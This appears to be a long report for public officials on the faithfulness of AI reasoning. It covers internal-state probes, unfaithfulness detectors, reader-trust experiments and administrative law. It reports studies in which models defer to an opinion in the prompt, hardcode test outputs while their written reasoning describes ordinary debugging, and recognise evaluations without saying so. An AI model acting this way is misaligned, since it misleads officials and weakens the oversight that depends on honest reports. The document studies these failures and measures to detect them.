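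Having the models reason step by step usually reduced this deference, so asking for reasons can be useful even when they are not faithful. The remaining cases were not easy to spot, because the reasoning was about as long, as complex and as positive in tone as when nobody had stated an opinion. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may defer less.

Du and colleagues tested how an opinion in the prompt affects a model's reasoning, using 100 accounts of personal disputes in which readers strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B took the writer's side 37% of the time without a hint, and 95% of the time when the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong. The share of responses with at least one reasoning step that made a lasting difference to the verdict fell from 58% to 15%. In most of the hinted responses, the verdict was more or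 less settled before the reasoning began, and nothing the model wrote afterwards, including any mention of the hint, had a lasting effect on it. The model is very small, so the size of the effect may not apply to a government tool.

An official can get some idea of whether a verdict rests on particular reasons by asking the same question again. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), models repeatedly checked whether texts followed instructions. Their verdicts were the same more than 99% of the time. Their stated reasons were stable over 90% of the time when the evidence was a specific item in the text, but only about 19–35% of the time on vaguer tasks, such as picking out ambiguous terms. If the housing system recommends grants ten times out of ten but gives a different main reason each time, none of those reasons can be essential to the choice. That may be harmless, because a good policy can have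 several good arguments, but the minister shouldn't assume that refuting the stated reason would have changed the advice.

Some of these tests are harder to interpret when a question has no right answer. A model that adopts the professor's wrong answer on an exam question has clearly made a mistake, but both recommendations on the housing question may be defensible. A swap can therefore show that the preference determined the recommendation, but not that it made the advice worse. The swap still works without an answer key because it compares two answers with each other. It also needs no access to the chain of thought, so a department can run it on any tool its staff already use.

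## What measurements inside the model show about its stated reasoning

In the hint tests and edits described so far, researchers change the text a model receives and observe its answer. Those with access to the model's internal numbers can also try to read its answer from those numbers while it is still reasoning.

At every token, each of a model's layers produces a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in one small Qwen model. This list is the model's internal state at that point, and it holds what the model has computed from the text so far, but nobody can read it directly. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these states, such as the answer the model will eventually give. To train one, researchers run the model on many questions, save its states, and label them with the answers the model went on to write, whether right or wrong.

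*MicroLens* (2026) gives a simple example of an early answer, using a tool that turns a model's internal states into words. Gemma 3 4B received a question whose answer was Canberra, with an instruction to think step by step. At the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning, the tool ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34 onwards. The model mentioned Australia only later.

### Answers that form before the reasoning

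Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built about the simplest probe possible for yes-or-no questions:

1. Record the model's state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning.
2. Average the states for questions the model went on to answer "yes", and separately for those it answered "no".
3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction that runs from "no" to "yes".
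4. Score each new question by how closely its state points in that direction.

The researchers tested five small models on four tasks. The results for Gemma 2 9B were typical. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
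| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe predicted answers in advance most accurately on the questions where reasoning improved accuracy least. On the question about acceptable behaviour, which is the closest of the four to a policy judgement, the probe scored at least 0.993 for every model.

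A model may still change an answer that a probe can read early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer, every model switched to that answer more than half the time on the anachronism task, even though the probes had scored 0.988 or higher on it. A model could therefore lean towards arrears grants from the start and still change its recommendation if its reasoning produced a strong objection.

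Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' states along the "yes" or "no" direction while the models wrote. In one case this reversed a correct verdict on a sentence about Lionel Messi, and the new reasoning included the false claim that Messi is a basketball player. Pushing in random directions flipped fewer answers. But they pushed at every token after the prompt, so the experiment shows that this direction affects the answer but doesn't show that the state at the colon had already settled it. Few answers flipped in a reasoning model they also tested.

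Similarly, in *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell from a model's internal states whether it would use a tool, such as a search engine, before it wrote the first word of its reasoning. Altering those states reversed the decision in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

### Easy questions and hard ones

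The best-known study of early answers, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), used much larger models. It tested GPT-OSS-120B and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps.

The researchers stopped each chain of thought at various points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. The first used a probe that combined the model's internal states from all the text so far. The second made the model answer immediately. In the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the unfinished reasoning and either named the option the model seemed likely to choose or indicated that the answer was not yet clear.

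On the recall questions, the first two methods were far more accurate than the reader at the start. The probe for DeepSeek-R1 beat chance even while the model was still processing the question. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence in one option stayed at or above 90% from the start of the reasoning to the end. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in the answer was already high when the model wrote that it needed to recall the term. The model then went through all four options three times.

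On the hard science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured how much the rise in the probe's accuracy during the reasoning differed from the rise in the reader's, where 0 means no difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 took longer to settle on an answer to the recall questions, probably because they could recall fewer of the answers.

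The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the model has become confident in an answer but keeps reasoning without disclosing that confidence. One result partly supports this description: stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut 68% of the text on recall questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. But continued reasoning can also work as a check. On a question about Python, the probe's prediction was the correct answer for an older version of the language, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model wrote that the question specified Python 3, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

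Reversals like that were about half as common, per step, in responses where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. An official who finds one in a chain of thought therefore has some evidence that the model had not settled on an answer when it began. This evidence is weak because the reversals did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's readings.

### What a probe is reading

*Committed Before Reasoning* (July 2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they write their reasoning. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), a reply to this line of work, Han, Kim and Jeon argue that being able to read an answer from a model's internal state does not prove that the model has decided on it. A model that weighs several options writes their names, and just before it writes a name, its state has to contain what it needs to produce that name,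 so a probe could be detecting the next word rather than a decision.

To separate the two, they trained one probe to predict the option the model was about to mention and another to predict its final answer from the same states. They tested the probes on logic puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, at points just before the model named a wrong option. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time. The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with about 19% for guessing.

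On exam questions the result reversed. With Qwen3-8B and a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. The probe beat its baseline by 40 percentage points even before the model had referred to any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so the probe was not simply solving the questions itself. This supports the finding that models often have an answer early on exam questions. It also means a probe that reads the final answer on one task may read something else on another. Han and colleagues can't tell what caused the reversal, because the model, the task and the probe all changed.

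Results also depend on the design of the probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, a simpler probe that looked at one token at a time was right 32% of the time, against 88% for the one that combined tokens. A researcher who had tried only the simpler probe might have concluded that the model had no early answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained two probes on the same internal states of Qwen3-8B, and the probes ranked two kinds of failed maths reasoning in opposite orders. Where a single step had ruined the reasoning, the probe that estimated whether the answer was correct rated 81% of the wrong answers as probably right.

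Probes can also show that reasoning mattered. In *Why2Speak*, a model had to decide whether to intervene. Before the model reasoned, a probe of its internal states scored 0.66, hardly better than a classifier given only the text (0.63). After it reasoned, the probe scored 0.98. For a model that answered without reasoning, a probe at the same early point scored 0.997, so the method could detect an early decision when one existed.

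### Putting internal states into words

A probe for the answer doesn't say whether the written reasoning is faithful. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, published in October, tried to detect that directly. Their system, VERITAS, uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to write later. It works as follows:

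1. Take pairs of chains of thought for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful, and divide each into fifths.
2. For each layer and each fifth, find the average difference between the internal states of the two groups.
3. Use the lens to find the words closest to that difference. "Text", "provided" and "assess" were among those that went with faithful reasoning.
4. Measure how strongly the states for a new chain match these words, where they match, and how the match changes along the way.
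5. Give these measurements to a simple classifier, which labels the chain faithful or unfaithful.

The researchers tested VERITAS on 2,320 chains of thought from five collections. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of faithful chains and the percentage of unfaithful chains labeled correctly. Guessing scores 50%. VERITAS averaged about 75%, ranging from 85–88% on questions with planted hints to 62–64% on biomedical questions. Small language models from 2024 that judged the text alone averaged 50–58%, but a current model might do much better.

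Suppose 20 of a department's 100 recommendations have unfaithful reasoning, and a detector labels 75% of each kind correctly. It would flag 15 of the 20 unfaithful recommendations and 20 of the 80 faithful ones. Of the 65 that passed, 5 would be unfaithful, or about 8%, compared with 20% of the original 100. But the department would have to investigate 35 recommendations to find the 15 unfaithful ones.

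The larger difficulty is that VERITAS mostly measured the internal states of different models from the ones that wrote the reasoning. Ten models wrote the reasoning for the questions with hints, and four others, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the rest. Wang, He and colleagues then fed the finished text to Llama 3.1 8B or a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and recorded that model's states. If GPT-4o mini's answer depended on something it never wrote down, the states of a Llama model processing the text would not contain it.

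The high score on hinted questions is also less impressive than it looks. All the chains in that collection ended in the hinted answer, and the label depended on whether the text mentioned the hint as an influence, which a stand-in model could detect by reading the text.

When the researchers trained VERITAS on one of the other four collections and applied it unchanged to another, it kept 88–90% of its accuracy. That is a drop from about 72% to roughly 64%, which reduces its lead over guessing from 22 percentage points to 14. Ministerial briefings would probably differ from exam questions more than these collections differ from one another.

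### How training can separate the steps from the answer

The arithmetic experiments of Wang and colleagues, the source of the earlier example 2 × 9 − 19, suggest how a model could learn to write steps that it doesn't use. They trained tiny models from scratch on two million chains of the form "problem, middle step, result". In some chains, they replaced a number in the problem or the middle step with a random one. A model could then predict the result from the middle step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two.

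When few of the middle steps were corrupted, the models learned to use them, even with clean data, where they could have got every result right without them. The researchers think training favours the simpler rule. Beyond a certain level of corruption, the models relied less and less on the middle step but kept writing it. When the researchers made the problem harder without changing the step, the models tolerated more corruption before they switched.

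The change could also happen within a single training run. With 1% of problems and 10% of steps corrupted, the model at first relied on the step. Its predictions then became close to random whenever the step and the problem disagreed, and by the end it ignored the step. The difference between its internal states on consistent and inconsistent chains rose sharply around the time of these changes, so the model seems to have learned to detect the conflict. When the problems were at least as unreliable as the steps, the model never came to ignore the step.

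If this carries over to language, a model trained on many official documents in which the published reasons fit the decisions poorly could learn to predict the decision from the circumstances and produce the reasons separately. The experiments tested a much simpler setting, with three-layer models, one-step reasoning and no reinforcement learning, the reward-based method that developers use to teach current models to reason at length.

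### Measuring what the answer depends on

Jia and colleagues, whose three conditions for a faithful chain of thought appeared earlier, turned two of them into a measurement based on gradients. A gradient says how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. For each token, they computed how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the numbers that represent that token. They then added up the results:

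```
prompt share    = sensitivity to the prompt ÷ total sensitivity
reasoning share = sensitivity to the chain of thought ÷ total sensitivity
```

If the total is 100, with 30 from the prompt, 60 from the chain of thought and 10 from the answer's own tokens, the prompt's share is 0.3 and the chain of thought's share is 0.6. A high prompt share suggests that the answer bypasses the written reasoning. On the housing question, a developer could also measure how sensitive the answer is to the one sentence that mentions the minister's preference.

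To check the measure, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four larger models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. The gradient shares put the two models in the same order, but this is only weak support, because a worthless measure would rank two models correctly half the time. Another of their measures, which compared the model's predictions with and without access to the chain of thought, ranked them in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues describe the measures as diagnostics, not definitive tests of cause. Gradients also describe the effects of tiny changes, so they may not show the effect of a large one, such as a minister changing sides.

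They then used the same idea in training. In the method that worked most consistently, only the tokens in the chain of thought contribute directly to the changes training makes to the model. They tried it on a task in which Gemma 3 models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. The models learned to cheat by writing programs that simply listed the expected outputs. These programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but the smaller model's passed only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the chain of thought almost never revealed the trick and described routine debugging instead. With the new method, the models still cheated, but the list of outputs usually appeared in the chain of thought too, where a reader could see it.

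A second experiment tested whether the effect extended to a situation not included in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints, then added wrong hints. Models trained by either method followed the hints about equally often. Under the new method, the hint appeared in the reasoning in around 90% of those cases, while under ordinary training the rate declined as training went on. As with Hase and Potts's method, the training led the model to disclose the hint's influence but did not remove it. A developer could train a model this way, but a department that buys access to a finished one could not.

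### Whether these tools could certify a recommendation

Certifying the housing recommendation would require access to the model's internal states, so a department that doesn't run an open-weight model would depend on the developer for that access.

Certification would also require a tool that works on policy questions, and nearly all the evidence comes from questions with known answers. Probes could still be trained on policy questions, because their labels are the model's own choices. A department could put several thousand two-option policy questions to an open model, record its choices, and train a probe to predict them. Training a detector of unfaithful reasoning is much harder, because it requires knowing what actually produced each answer in the training set, and researchers usually know this only when they have introduced the cause themselves.

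Even an accurate probe would give the official ambiguous results. Suppose it reads "grants" with 95% confidence before the reasoning starts. That reading would be the same whether the model followed the office's known preference or the documents in its input pointed clearly to grants. If the probe finds no early answer, the model may have decided during the reasoning, or the probe may have missed an earlier decision.

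An official would learn more by combining a probe with the swap test. If adding a sentence about the minister's preference moves the probe's early reading from an even split to 95% for grants, the model probably made its choice before writing out its reasoning. But the swap test alone is enough to show whether the preference changes the recommendation.

Developers examine models' internal states, mainly to look for misconduct. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates these states into sentences. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found signs that the model had identified some tests as tests without stating this in its output. The tool's training does not directly reward accurate sentences, so the researchers corroborated their findings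 with other methods. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) presents probes that detect in real time when an AI agent is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

No developer or government appears to have published a check of this kind on advice to officials. Even for the broader task of monitoring AI systems, many techniques are new and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) published on 2 December by the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government.

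The need for such tools may be growing. Anthropic is putting more effort into monitoring internal states, partly because written reasoning may become less revealing (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the probe studies used open models that are older or far smaller than these, so they may understate how much the newest models leave out of their written reasoning.

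## How citations and explanations affect the people who read them

Most officials can't probe a model's internal states and won't have time to run swap tests, so they decide how much to believe a recommendation partly from its citations and rationale. They risk overreliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. Experiments with readers have found that citations sometimes reduce overreliance, while explanations often increase it.

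### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, each a bracketed number that showed a web address when they moved the mouse over it. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for pages that matched the answer, while others saw unrelated addresses taken from earlier participants' questions.

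Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was too small to be meaningful. Even the rise from none to five was modest, at about a fifth of the ratings' standard deviation.

The paper reports that trust rose even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is thin. In the statistical model, adding citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, which leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none. The researchers didn't test whether that gap could be chance, and the 0.39 and 0.27 estimates are each uncertain by about 0.09 either way. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. A safer but still worrying reading is that irrelevant citations did not clearly reduce trust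 compared with having none.

Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%, and they trusted those answers less. The researchers didn't assign anyone to check, and people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to look, so this doesn't show that checking made them sceptical. Ding and colleagues had predicted the link between checking and lower trust, on the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Hovering also showed only a web address, from which participants could have learned very little. Those who uncovered a random citation trusted the next few answers no less than before, which would be surprising if checking had caused the doubt. To test whether checking lowers trust, researchers would have to make a random half of the participants check.

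### Explanations raise agreement with wrong answers

Trust ratings also can't show whether readers end up believing the right things. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults in August 2024. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose text the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Participants didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

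| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made participants agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. In the first two rows, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants agreed with right answers more often than with wrong ones only when sources were present.

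Participants also rated how well Theta justified each answer, from 1 to 7. Explanations without sources scored 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. An official who judges the housing page by how well argued it seems may therefore learn nothing about whether it is correct.

Participants agreed with wrong answers somewhat less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. The one about Brazil's share of its continent's population answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. These three questions may have differed from the others in other ways too, but most participants evidently accepted an answer that the explanation disproved.

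Which format works best depends on how accurate the system is. Theta was right half the time, and participants answered correctly 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both sources and an explanation. If they had reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, they would have answered correctly 69.2% of the time with sources alone (0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8) and 74.2% with both. The two formats would give equal results with a system that was right about 57% of the time. But a reader who accepted every answer from the 90% system would be right 90% of the time, so a department would need to know whether its officials' checks correct more errors than they introduce.

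### How often readers open the sources

In the same experiment, participants on average opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that had any. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, and 45 did so every time.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and about 20% when no sources were provided. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Participants who opened a source also took about twice as long, at 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1, and 63% of them still gave the wrong answer, although the source was real and relevant. The experiment included no fabricated or misapplied sources, so it can't show how readers would respond to the kinds of citation found in the grant notices and the audits.

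People check more when someone is watching. In a smaller study in June 2024, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people over video as they used GPT-4o and thought aloud. The participants checked sources in 64% of the cases where sources were available. A department that pilots a tool with staff who know they are being watched may therefore overestimate how often staff will check sources later. Tools with clickable citations could record how often staff open sources in ordinary use, although opening a source is only the first step in checking it.

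The 16 participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Asking the chatbot more questions seems a poor substitute for opening the source.

Nine of the 16 thought that ChatGPT's responses gave at least a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers. One said that a citation was itself an explanation, because it implied that the information came from that source. The tests of citation faithfulness described earlier show why this natural reading of a footnote can be wrong.

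### When the page displays the calculation

In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tried a kind of citation that takes much less effort to check. Their chatbot analyses records of visits to a shopping website. When a reader points at a figure in its answer, a panel beside the text lists the steps that produced it, such as which visitors the software included and what it counted.

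In each of two experiments, 90 people whose work involved data analysis rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw the claims alone, another saw them with the computer code behind them, which Claude Code had written, and the third saw the citation panels. All ten claims were correct in the first experiment, and both code and citations raised the ratings by about the same amount. In the second experiment, four claims were wrong:

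| | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| With code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| With citations | 2.79 | −2.17 |

One wrong claim was that a website had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the figure was 1,844. Another was about customers aged 45–70, but the calculation included all ages. More than half the people in the code group had little or no programming experience, so it isn't surprising that many missed such errors.

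However, the citation group had a large advantage because the software marked every wrong claim in red and highlighted the conflicting step in the panel. The experiment therefore tested citations combined with an error detector that never missed an error or raised a false alarm. The earlier tests of automatic checkers showed that no such detector exists for ordinary policy claims, and a department that had one could simply correct the page. If a real detector caught three of the four errors, readers might trust the unmarked fourth more than they would have without the detector.

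Marking the errors also lowered opinions of the whole system. The citation group rated the system's overall reliability at 0.77 and the code group rated it at 1.80, though both groups saw the same claims.

The three studies' results differ partly because checking was easier in each study than in the one before. Participants in the trust experiment saw only an address unless they looked further, those who answered Theta's questions could open a page that probably contained the answer, and those who rated data claims were shown the calculation. The researchers also measured different things. A person can trust an answer more without being any more likely to act on it, and Law and colleagues caution that their ratings don't show whether anyone made better decisions.

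The tasks also resemble each other more than they resemble policy advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier research on overreliance mostly used multiple-choice questions with right and wrong answers. Whether grants cut evictions by a fifth is a similar question, but the choice between grants and allowances mostly doesn't have a right or wrong answer.

### Explanations that make checking easier

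Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They count a decision as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Their theory fits much of this evidence.

They illustrate this with a maze. An AI claims that there is a way through, and a person must decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, the person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the path, the person can follow it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Even an AI that is often wrong can then be useful, because the person can reject its bad paths and has to solve only those mazes unaided.

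Suppose an official needs 60 minutes to answer a question alone, the system is right 80% of the time, and a check always reveals whether it is right. An official who checks the system's answer first, and starts over if it is wrong, spends the checking time plus an average of 12 minutes (0.2 × 60), so checking saves time only if it takes less than 48 minutes. Finding the auditor's sentence about administrative costs takes well under 48 minutes. Establishing whether the page omits important studies may take longer, because the evidence-review trial suggested that this can take as long as the original search.

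Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, people given AI explanations did no better than the person or the AI working alone, whichever was better. In three more they did do better, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The remaining five were clear successes, and the only five in which Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. They made that judgement after the results were public, so they could have been more inclined to call an explanation verifiable when it had worked.

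In most of the failures, the explanations showed which features had influenced the AI, such as the words that led it to call a review positive. A reader can find those words reasonable and still not know whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld therefore think that faithfulness matters little for a single decision, and that an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it lets the reader check the answer. Górski's view of legal justification is similar.

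Suppose the maze had three exits and the AI recommended the nearest, drawing only the path to that one. The person could confirm that the path works but not that it is the shortest. Fok and Weld predict that this explanation won't help much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. The housing page has the same gap because it cites a result on evictions for grants but none for allowances.

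They also object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Two loan applications can be identical, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. It would be odd to say the bank was right to follow the same advice in one case and wrong in the other. They would instead ask whether the decision-maker relied on whichever could be expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI's. That test suits policy, where nobody may ever learn what would have happened under the option not chosen.

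### Experiments and evidence on officials

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public recruited online. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied public-sector decisions more directly. They gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. They tested for automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite warning signs, and found none, since people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. But people could still have deferred too much to both.

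Their second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They later ran a version with Dutch civil servants, shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. They again found no automation bias, but they also found no selective adherence, which they thought might be because the scandal had made people more aware of discrimination.

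Selective adherence could matter for policy advice even where ethnicity isn't involved. An official who already favours grants may check the source of a surprising claim about allowances but accept a convenient claim about grants without checking. The experiments didn't test this, although the police force that expected trouble from Maccabi supporters seems to have treated its evidence similarly.

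Some evidence from real work is encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied decisions made with erroneous algorithmic scores. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites it as evidence that staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were able to override many of its errors. These staff had other information about the families, whereas a minister's office may know little about a subject beyond what is on the page.

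Research is mixed on whether people rely more on AI when tasks are harder. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that complexity and time pressure may increase overreliance on decision aids. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated text when the work demanded more advanced thinking. These findings may be compatible, because someone can enjoy writing an argument and still not want to check 20 footnotes under a deadline.

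### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required "meaningful" oversight. The last group typically called for officials to understand the system, be able to override it, and weigh its advice against everything else they knew.

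Green's first criticism is that people mostly can't do this reliably. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrode risk-assessment tools, typically in ways that made outcomes worse. Explanations could increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify. This last finding is a particular problem for departments whose main safeguard is telling staff to check AI output.

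Algorithms can also affect decisions that people believe they are making independently. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. A housing page that reports evictions per pound could make evictions seem more important than incomes, even to an official who ignores its recommendation.

Green's second criticism is that requiring oversight can make matters worse by reassuring the public that a flawed system is safe and by shifting blame from the leaders who bought the system to the staff who failed to catch its mistakes. Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why a system suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human checks work. The agency could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

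Much of Green's evidence comes from risk scores and other predictions about individuals. Cited advice gives an official more to check than a risk score does, because the official can open the source. Public approval would also be hard to arrange for a general chatbot that staff use for hundreds of tasks. But the demand for evidence applies equally to cited advice. A department could insert misapplied sources into practice briefings, give them to the officials who normally review such papers, and count how many they find. If they find two out of ten, requiring them to verify every source does little to protect the minister.

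### Judging first and other remedies

One popular remedy is to make people form a judgement before they see the advice. This is a type of cognitive forcing, a group of methods that aim to make people think harder about each case. It may help because, as Fok and Weld note in their review, people who see an explanation before they have formed a view can become anchored to it. They also report that such methods improve accuracy, but their main drawback is that they take more time and effort and leave people less satisfied.

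People may give their own early judgement little weight once they see advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made a forecast about a municipal task, received numerical advice, and then made a final forecast. When the advice came from two AI systems, they gave their first forecast only about a third of the weight. At that weighting, an official who estimated that grants would prevent 30 evictions would move to about 50 if both systems estimated 60. Relying on the systems this much is sensible if they are usually better than the official, but dangerous if they share an error. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether judging first made people more independent.

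Before reading the page on the housing question, an official could list the facts that would settle the choice, such as each scheme's cost per eviction prevented and its effect on incomes. The official could then see that the page gives no figure for evictions under allowances. This seems more useful than guessing at a number, because the page's main fault is an omission, though no experiment described here has tested it.

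Fok and Weld also suggest that the option raised earlier, asking for the case for each scheme instead of a recommendation, could reduce anchoring because the reader has to make the choice. It would also partly address the maze problem by covering both exits.

Changing the page would take less work. Kim and colleagues suggest putting sources above the explanation or making them more prominent, because a satisfying explanation may discourage people from opening them. They found only weak evidence of this effect in their experiment, where participants opened sources for 28% of correct answers without an explanation and 25% of those with one.

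Guidance also has to reach the people who use the tools. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public-sector workers in several countries, found that frontline staff used generative AI at least as much as others but knew less about the rules. It recommends attaching guidance to the tools instead of only publishing it. A reminder to verify beside each citation might be harder to miss than a policy document, but Green's evidence suggests that such instructions often fail.

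Making people answer for their decisions may work better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. A department could require the official who signs a submission to record which sources they opened and what they found there. Fairness would also require giving the official time to read them. Otherwise the record would mainly serve to establish whom to blame, the purpose Green warns about.

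## What public law asks of stated reasons

In many countries, officials must give reasons for at least some of their decisions, and a court can overturn a decision if the reasons are missing or seriously inadequate. Reasons help the people affected decide whether to object, and they give judges something to review. Writing them down may also make officials think harder. The duty to give reasons mostly applies to the final decision, so an AI recommendation usually comes before a court only because an official acted on it.

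American courts have worked out in unusual detail what counts as an acceptable reason. Suppose, for example, that a US federal agency had to choose between the two rent-support schemes and published the housing page as its explanation.

### Whether the evidence fits the choice

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The usual test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 Supreme Court case. The government had scrapped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts because it expected people to detach the belts. It had not considered requiring airbags alone, and the Court found the decision arbitrary.

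Under this test, an agency must examine the relevant data and show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). An agency fails the test if it entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it.

The first of these failings is close to a lack of support. If the auditor's report is about a third scheme, the agency has no evidence for its claim about administrative costs. The HHS grant notices had a similar weakness. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that HHS acknowledged in the notices that there was almost no evidence that the required "body literacy" teaching prevents pregnancy.

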